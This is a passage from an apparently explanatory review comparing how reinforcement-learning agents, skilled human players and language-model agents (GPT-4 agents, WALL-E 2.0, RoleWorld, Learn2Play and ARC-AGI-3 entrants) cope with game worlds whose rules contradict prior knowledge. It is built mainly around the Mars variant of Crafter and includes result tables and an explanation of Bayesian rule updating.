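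On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, but people solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever occurs in AdA's training.

AdA needed a good memory to adapt. It uses a transformer, a network that can refer back directly to hundreds of earlier moments. On these tasks, the team found that an ordinary recurrent network, the kind of memory DreamerV3 has, could not adapt, but it reached most of the transformer's performance when given access to stored earlier states. A DreamerV3 trained on many rule sets might therefore also need a better memory.

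AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. At the game's 30 frames per second, that many steps would take more than a century. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which offers a faster grid version of such tasks, puts a single training run of AdA at five weeks. Agents of the same size scored lower on new tasks when they were trained on a smaller pool of 200 million.

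### What each approach requires

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Experience after the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFo buffer | a measure of closeness, learned from random play | further training in the changed area | one reward |
| Curious Replay | nothing extra | 250,000 steps in the test with released joints | a new object, freer joints, a new background |
| WorldCloner | objects and positions as symbols | roughly 80,000 to 1.1 million steps | which key works, whether lava kills |
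| DreamerV3 with context | 100 training settings and the true value of each parameter | none | gravity, pole length, motor strength |
| AdA | billions of tasks with different rules | 1 to 13 trials, at most 3,900 steps | how objects combine |

Agents that relearn need no advance knowledge of what might change, but they must train again after each change, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. When agents train on many rule sets, the extra training happens before the change, but the designer must know which kinds of rule could vary, even if not which values they will take.

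The grid-world experiments come closest to the rule changes in Mars, because their changed rule directly contradicts what the agent learned during long training. However, they changed only one rule at a time, while Task. Dep changes what every block yields. The tests of DreamerV3 with context varied only physical quantities.

AdA faced new rules about objects, but they didn't contradict its training in the same sense. A pair of objects could produce one thing in one task and something else in the next, so AdA had no reason to expect a fixed result. AdA resembles a learner who assumes that each world has its own yield for stone. The 1,000 test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were new but still in distribution. AdA's failure with the tool suggests that it adapts less well when a task requires something outside the usual range.

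Mars generates new rule sets automatically, so it could be used for a similar experiment that trains agents on many of them, but Tang and colleagues trained each of their agents in a single world. Training on many rule sets would not be enough without a capable learner. In Tape, agents that trained on many rules rarely succeeded even under familiar ones.

Repeated trials like AdA's would also matter. In the Mars world where walking into water kills, a frozen agent could die in the first trial and use what it learned from that in the second.

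## People and language-model agents in worlds with unfamiliar rules

People who already play Crafter well can learn an altered Mars world within five games. Agents built on large language models did much worse when researchers first tried them there in 2024, because they kept relying on what they knew about ordinary worlds. Newer agents keep a separate record of the rules they observe. With a hand-designed planner, the best of them gets more reward in six of the seven worlds than a DreamerV3 agent trained there for a million steps.

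### Skilled players after five games

Tang and colleagues invited skilled Crafter players to try the seven test worlds. After five games of practice, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18 out of a possible 22, while natively trained DreamerV3 agents averaged 7.9. Five games last at most 50,000 steps, a twentieth of DreamerV3's training.

They even beat the 14.3 that Hafner's experts averaged in ordinary Crafter. These players may have been better, but some altered worlds also make rare achievements easy. In Task. Dep, for example, players can mine a diamond by hand.

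The test was meant to check that the worlds are playable, not to study human learning. Tang and colleagues don't say how many players took part, how they did in each world, or whether the figures of 16 to 18 are averages or come from the best games. The players also already knew the controls, the 22 achievements and the usual order of tools, and they probably knew that some rules would be different.

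In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They made versions of a simple game that hid different kinds of visual information, such as what an object is. Removing some of these cues increased the time people needed to finish from about 2 minutes to over 20. Very general expectations were critical, for example that the screen contains distinct objects and that similar-looking things behave alike.

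Mars leaves these general expectations intact. In Task. Dep, stone yields diamonds, but every block of stone still looks the same and yields the same thing, so a player who gets one diamond from stone can correctly infer that other stone will yield diamonds too. People might adapt much more slowly if each block followed its own rule. The people in the HackAtari study could rely on the same general expectations, and they did not systematically get worse when a game became simpler.

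### GPT-4 in Mars

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, and its predictions come to reflect how things usually work. Tang and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4, then one of the strongest such models. Because the agents could not take in images, a program described each screen in words, listing nearby objects with their coordinates, the player's health and other levels, and the inventory. Unlike DreamerV3, these agents were warned in their instructions that the game was counter-commonsense and that some of its mechanics differed from Minecraft's.

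The four agents differed in what they kept from experience. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions and keeps only its recent steps. Reflexion also writes comments on its recent play. Skill Library stores plans that have worked. Induction from Reflection (IfR), which Tang and colleagues designed, adds a list of rules that the model infers after each subgoal. Skill Library and IfR played five learning episodes before the test.

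| Agent | Ordinary Crafter | Mean of the seven altered worlds |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Reflexion | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Skill Library | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| IfR | 9.0 | 5.5 |

Scores differed widely between worlds, which the means don't show. Skill Library earned 9.5 in Terrain, more than it did in ordinary Crafter. No agent earned more than 3.3 in Surv. Task. or more than 0.7 in the "All three" world.

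Tang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the rules that IfR wrote down with the true ones. Precision, the share of IfR's rules that were correct, was at most 0.68. Recall, the share of the true rules that IfR found, was at most 0.28. IfR found rules about terrain most easily and rules about task dependencies least easily.

Recall was low partly because the agents did not try things that common sense rules out. In Task. Dep, a player can mine a diamond block by hand and get coal, but the agent never deliberately tried this when it lacked an iron pickaxe. It once mined a diamond block by accident and received coal, but it recorded the rule that interacting with a diamond block yields a diamond.

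Skill Library made a similar mistake in the same world. Its controller mined grass by accident and got wood, which completed the task of collecting wood. The agent then saved the plan it had been following, which was to mine a tree, and reused that plan later. It earned 1.5 in this world, compared with 5.0 for ReAct, which stores no plans.

### Knowing a rule but not using it

Finding the rules was only part of ReAct's problem. When Tang and colleagues gave it the true rules of Surv. Task., its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, still only about half of the 9.6 earned by the natively trained DreamerV3. Some of that gap is a difference in general skill, because even in ordinary Crafter, ReAct with the rules earned 7.9, about two-thirds of DreamerV3's reward. The rest may come from the difficulty of acting on rules that contradict common sense.

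The agents' written reasoning shows how this happened. In Task. Dep, where a table requires two diamonds, one agent failed to place a table. In its reflection step, it correctly recognized that it needed two diamonds and concluded that it should get them first. But its new plan still began with mining grass for more wood and then placing the table, as in Crafter.

Tang and colleagues also tested ReAct with the rules of ordinary Crafter instead. Its reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8 in Task. Dep and changed by at most 0.7 in the other six altered worlds. The drop is unusually clear evidence that prior knowledge caused some of the failures, because the model and the world stayed the same and only the reminder of the ordinary rules was new.

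### Two different sources of wrong expectations

In Task. Dep, a GPT-4 agent and a Crafter-trained DreamerV3 both have reason to look for wood and try to build a table with it. DreamerV3 learned this habit only from its training world, while GPT-4 learned from text to expect that wood makes a table. The GPT-4 agent therefore brings that expectation into every world and can keep it even after several learning episodes in one.

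GPT-4 is easier to adapt to a new rule in one respect, because its instructions can state the rule. DreamerV3 takes no written instructions, so it would have to train further.

But an agent can make a correct statement and still plan incorrectly. For example, the agent that recognised the need for two diamonds then went to collect wood. Researchers can try to prevent such errors without any training by adding a program that checks each plan against the recorded rules.

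### Checking an action before taking it

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and a language model predicts whether it will succeed. Short pieces of code, each expressing one learned rule, then override the prediction if it conflicts with a rule. One rule might be that making a tool fails unless a table is nearby. If the code predicts failure, the agent receives an explanation and proposes something else.

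The system learns rules from the agent's wrong predictions. After the agent acts, the system compares the predicted outcome with the real one, and a language model suggests rules that would explain the difference. The system turns these rules into code and keeps a small set that corrects as many of the wrong predictions as possible. It also maintains a graph of what each item requires and a map of the objects the agent has seen.

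After several rounds of learning, the rules corrected 92% of a set of transitions that the language model had first predicted wrongly. The average reward over the seven worlds rose from 3.6 to 6.7. WALL-E 2.0 learned in the test worlds themselves, but it used only 5,600 steps of experience, while the natively trained DreamerV3 used a million. WALL-E 2.0 also uses its model at decision time, so a corrected prediction can change its next action.

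WALL-E 2.0 did best when only one kind of rule had changed. In the Survival world it earned 13.8, more than the 9.5 it earned in ordinary Crafter, though its results there varied widely because games that start near a herd of arrow-shooting cows often end early. In the All three world it earned 1.3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rule format can't capture more complex mechanics. Another possible reason is that the model predicts only success or failure. If mining stone succeeds but yields a diamond, that prediction alone doesn't show what the player now holds.

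### RoleWorld: what an object does and which object does it

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, separate general knowledge, such as that some things yield a resource when the player uses the right tool on them, from specific knowledge, such as that trees yield wood. The earlier agents mixed the two together. A rule change in Mars usually alters the specific facts and leaves the general ones intact.

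In RoleWorld, a role is a function that an object serves, such as yielding a resource. Each role has parameters, such as the tool required and the item received. In Crafter, a tree has the role of resource provider, which in its case requires no tool and gives wood. The rules of the game refer only to roles. One rule, in simplified form, is that a player who interacts with a resource provider while holding the required tool receives the provider's item. An object can have several roles at once. Stone, for example, may both provide a resource and block the player's way.

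A language model called the teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, builds this library from at most five episodes in the ordinary world, of up to 1,000 steps each. It can also restore earlier game states and set up experiments to compare explanations. It writes the roles, the rules and a decision aid that shows the player's available actions with their requirements, likely effects and uncertainties.

In an altered world, there is no teacher, and a second language model chooses the actions. The roles and rules stay fixed. The only things that can change are which roles each object fills and the values of their parameters.

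### How RoleWorld revises its beliefs

RoleWorld starts with the assignments that were right in Crafter and treats them as guesses. Let $H$ be one combination of guesses about the objects involved in an interaction. After each action, RoleWorld weights its belief in $H$ by the probability that $H$ gave to the observed outcome, $o_t$:

$$P_t(H) \propto P_{t-1}(H)\,P(o_t \mid H)$$

The belief-tracking agent in Tape used the same kind of update to identify its hidden rule.

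Suppose RoleWorld assigns equal probability to two guesses, that grass yields a sapling half the time and that it does so one time in ten. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.125 under the first guess and 0.729 under the second, so observing them raises the second guess's probability from 50% to 85%. When a rule involves no chance, a single observation can rule out a guess. If stone yields a diamond once, the probability that it always yields stone drops to zero.

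Often none of the current guesses fits, and RoleWorld must form a new one. If the effect was of the expected kind but had a different value, such as coal instead of wood, it first tries new parameters. If the effect was of a different kind and new parameters can't explain it, RoleWorld tries other roles for the object. It accepts a revision only if the new explanation fits all interactions so far in the episode better than the old one, as measured by the sum of $\log_2 P(o_i \mid H)$ over them.

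Xiao and colleagues tested this process separately by starting it in ordinary Crafter with deliberate errors. When 90% of the parameter values were wrong, 300 test interactions raised the share of correct values to 65% and reduced the average prediction error from 51% to 15%. Wrong roles were easier to correct. When 90% of them were wrong, every role was right after 100 tests, and the error fell from 89% to 3% after 300. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a wrong role produces a plainly different effect, while a wrong parameter may show only under particular conditions, such as when the player lacks a tool.

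### RoleWorld's results in the altered worlds

The table shows average rewards in the Mars worlds. In the "frozen" column, RoleWorld never updates its Crafter assignments. In the next two columns, it updates them, with different language models choosing the actions. Qwen3-8B is a small open model. In the last column, a program that Xiao and colleagues designed by hand replaces the language model.

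| World | WALL-E 2.0 | RoleWorld, frozen, Qwen3-8B | RoleWorld, Qwen3-8B | RoleWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | RoleWorld, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 10.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Survival | 13.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| Task. Dep | 6.4 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Terr. Surv. | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Terr. Task. | 5.8 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Surv. Task. | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
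| All three | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 12.2 |

With Qwen3-8B, updating raises the mean from 4.9 to 6.5, and more than half of that gain comes from Task. Dep. The frozen version did slightly better in Terrain, Survival and Surv. Task., though by less than the usual variation between games. RoleWorld therefore benefits from updating mainly where its old assignments block progress. In Task. Dep, trees no longer yield wood and tables no longer require it, so an agent that can't revise its old beliefs about them can make almost no progress.

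Task. Dep also required every part of the updating process. When RoleWorld could revise parameters but not roles, it earned 1.4 there. When it could revise both but its decision aid no longer encouraged it to test uncertain guesses, it earned 1.2. Averaged over all seven worlds, this last version earned 3.6, less than the frozen version. It rarely produced surprises, so its ability to learn from them was of little use, just as an agent that walks around harmless lava never finds out that the lava is safe.

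Without the decision aid, RoleWorld averaged 1.2, hardly more than the 1.0 of Qwen3-8B acting alone. RoleWorld was still updating its beliefs and receiving the predicted effects of its actions, but the small model evidently could not use that information to act well without help.

### Using the rules well

The planner uses the same roles and updating process but nearly doubles the mean reward, from 6.5 to 12.2. It puts survival first, then unfinished achievements. For each goal, it looks for an action that should produce the desired result and works backwards through the requirements. It plans routes on a map of everything it has seen. When it gets stuck, it runs the experiment that should reveal the most for the effort it takes.

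Surv. Task. shows most clearly how much the way actions are chosen matters. The three versions in the table that used a language model to choose actions earned between 4.3 and 4.8, whether or not they updated their beliefs. In 2024, GPT-4 earned 4.9 in the same world when it was given the true rules. The planner earned 15.8. Not knowing the rules doesn't seem to be what held the language models back in this world.

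In Task. Dep the planner earned 8.3, about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. Discovering the rules may be the main difficulty there, although the planner's choices also affect what it discovers. The planner is not a general solution, because its designers built in its order of priorities and its method of working backwards from a goal.

### Comparing RoleWorld with DreamerV3

RoleWorld's planner version beats the natively trained DreamerV3 in every world except Task. Dep, where RoleWorld earns 8.3 and DreamerV3 earns 8.8. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RoleWorld averages 8.1 against DreamerV3's 7.9. Each test game is effectively RoleWorld's first in that world, because it always starts from what it learned in ordinary Crafter.

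The frozen version of RoleWorld is the closest counterpart to the Crafter-trained DreamerV3, since neither can revise what it learned in Crafter. The frozen RoleWorld averages 4.9 and DreamerV3 3.6. In Terrain, which keeps all of Crafter's rules, RoleWorld earns 9.7 and DreamerV3 only 5.3. RoleWorld mostly stores the effects of actions, which don't change in Terrain, while DreamerV3 has also learned where to look for things and what scenes usually look like. In Task. Dep, however, RoleWorld earns 0.9 and DreamerV3 3.0.

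These comparisons don't show that roles are a better form of knowledge than a neural network, because almost everything else differs too.

| Player | Input | Earlier experience | Practice in the test world | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained in Crafter | image | 1 million steps of Crafter | none | 3.6 |
| DreamerV3, natively trained | image | none | 1 million steps | 7.9 |
| GPT-4 with IfR | text | large collections of text | 5 episodes | 5.5 |
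| WALL-E 2.0 | text | large collections of text | 5,600 steps | 6.7 |
| RoleWorld | text | large collections of text; up to 5 episodes of Crafter, plus experiments | none | 6.5 to 12.2 |
| Skilled people | not stated | everyday life and Crafter | 5 games | 16 to 18 |

The text input names every object and gives its position, so RoleWorld can't lose reward by misreading an unfamiliar scene, as DreamerV3 may.

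Xiao and colleagues also gave RoleWorld much of its structure in advance, including the language in which the teacher writes rules and the events and effects those rules can use. They consider only changes that the existing roles and rules can express. This suits Mars particularly well, because Mars creates its worlds by changing entries such as the required tool and the item received, which are close to RoleWorld's parameters. The library might not be able to express a new kind of rule, such as wood rotting after 100 steps.

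The test conditions also differ. Xiao and colleagues stopped each game after 1,000 steps, while an ordinary Crafter game can last 10,000, so their agents may have had less time to earn rewards. Their version of the game may also be different, since grass in their default world yields a sapling half the time, while Tang and colleagues list a probability of one in ten. ReAct averaged 3.0 with GPT-5.6 Luna in these tests, less than its 4.6 with the much older GPT-4 in 2024, which is another reason to give small differences between the papers little weight.

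WorldCoder, an agent that writes its world model as a program, is a fairer comparison. Xiao and colleagues gave it the same limit of five episodes in ordinary Crafter and let it revise its program during the test. It averaged 2.5 with Qwen3-8B and 2.7 with GPT-5.6 Luna. RoleWorld's advantage therefore doesn't come only from using a language model or from learning during the game.

Xiao and colleagues report rewards only for the seven altered worlds, and only for a RoleWorld library built in ordinary Crafter. They don't compare it with a library built in each altered world, so the results don't show how much reward RoleWorld loses from moving its library to a world with different rules.

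### New games with hidden rules

A test like Mars can be hard to interpret once its rules are public. The Mars paper has been available since 2024 and lists the rules of all seven worlds, so a recent language model may have trained on them. ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.7 in Task. Dep, which suggests that any such training helped little, but new games avoid the problem.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game set in an office, working hard doesn't lead to promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch does. Agents play each game 5 or 10 times with fixed weights and may keep notes or records between attempts. A score of 100 represents the best known or estimated result.

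Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1 on their best attempts. With Claude Opus 5, the average was 74.5 in a general-purpose harness (the software that manages a model's memory and tools) and 81.8 in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer. The agents also improved with practice. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 27 points higher in its later attempts than in its first ones. In a simpler set-up, when Li and colleagues erased Claude Opus 5's memory after each attempt, it did not improve. The gains therefore depended on what the agent kept from earlier attempts, not only on what it knew beforehand.

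Li and colleagues report that the best human players reached a higher peak score than the agents, 84.3. That figure takes the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while the agents' figures average the peaks of three runs. The average student's best attempt scored 43.6, well below the strongest agents but above the weakest, GPT-5 Mini, which scored 34.0. Over all attempts, the best players averaged 53.5, compared with 62.3 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

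The top human players varied their strategies more than the agents did. The similarity of their action sequences from one attempt to the next averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for agents. After a setback, the human players set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for agents. With so few human cases, this second difference could be due to chance.

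Several mistakes resemble those of GPT-4 in Mars. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried to combine one pair of valuable gems and failed. Its notes then included a rule against ever combining valuable gems, which ruled out a combination that would have worked. In another game, an agent knew which guests could not stay near each other but assigned rooms one at a time until no safe room was left for the last guest.

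Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout on each attempt but keep the underlying rule. In one of them, the player chooses dishes for a king with fixed tastes. An agent using GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on every menu, even though the king had rejected some of those dishes. An agent using Claude Opus 5 worked out which features the king required and used them to choose from new menus. Under the same harness, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell by more than half when the details changed, while Claude Opus 5's fell by about a seventh.

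### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, gives players neither the rules nor the goal. They see coloured grids, press keys or click, and have to work out from the results what counts as winning. Later levels add new mechanisms or combine old ones. The score measures how efficiently an agent uses its actions compared with people.

Scores on this benchmark rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates that result to 24 July. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Several other models from October and November still scored below 6%.

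Much of the improvement came from letting models keep what they had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a change to the software around GPT-5.6 that retained the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only notes of its choice and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed software that preserved its reasoning to score 100%. An agent with fixed weights can store a newly discovered rule only in its memory, so if it loses that memory, it has to discover the rule again.

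In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played these games. They collected 144 successful games from 64 participants and compared them with public records of language-model agents. Both groups drew analogies with things outside the game, people in 26% of their games and agents in 22% of their successful ones. One participant took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object didn't behave like one.

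People worked out 4% of mechanisms before seeing them in action, and agents worked out 7% to 11%, depending on the system. When acting to gain information, people explored without a specific hypothesis in 41% of cases, and agents did so in 11%. People also relied more often than agents did on a rough idea of a mechanism, such as that an enemy follows the player, without working out its exact timing.

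Players who accepted a wrong rule usually corrected it later. People did so in 11 of 15 recorded cases, and agents in 451 of 593. These rates probably overstate how well players recover in general, because Liu and colleagues analysed only successful games. A player who never gave up a wrong belief would often have failed to finish and so been left out of the data.

The rules of ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but they rarely contradict what a player already believes. Players have no fixed expectation of what a purple square does, as they do that trees yield wood. Liu and colleagues note that familiar ideas let players predict some mechanisms without much exploration, and recommend that future tests include rules that defy such ideas, citing Mars as an example. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the best current agents can discover new rules, but not how they cope when a rule they take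 for granted is wrong. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the language models that chose actions in RoleWorld's Mars tests, are not among ARC-AGI-3's top scorers.
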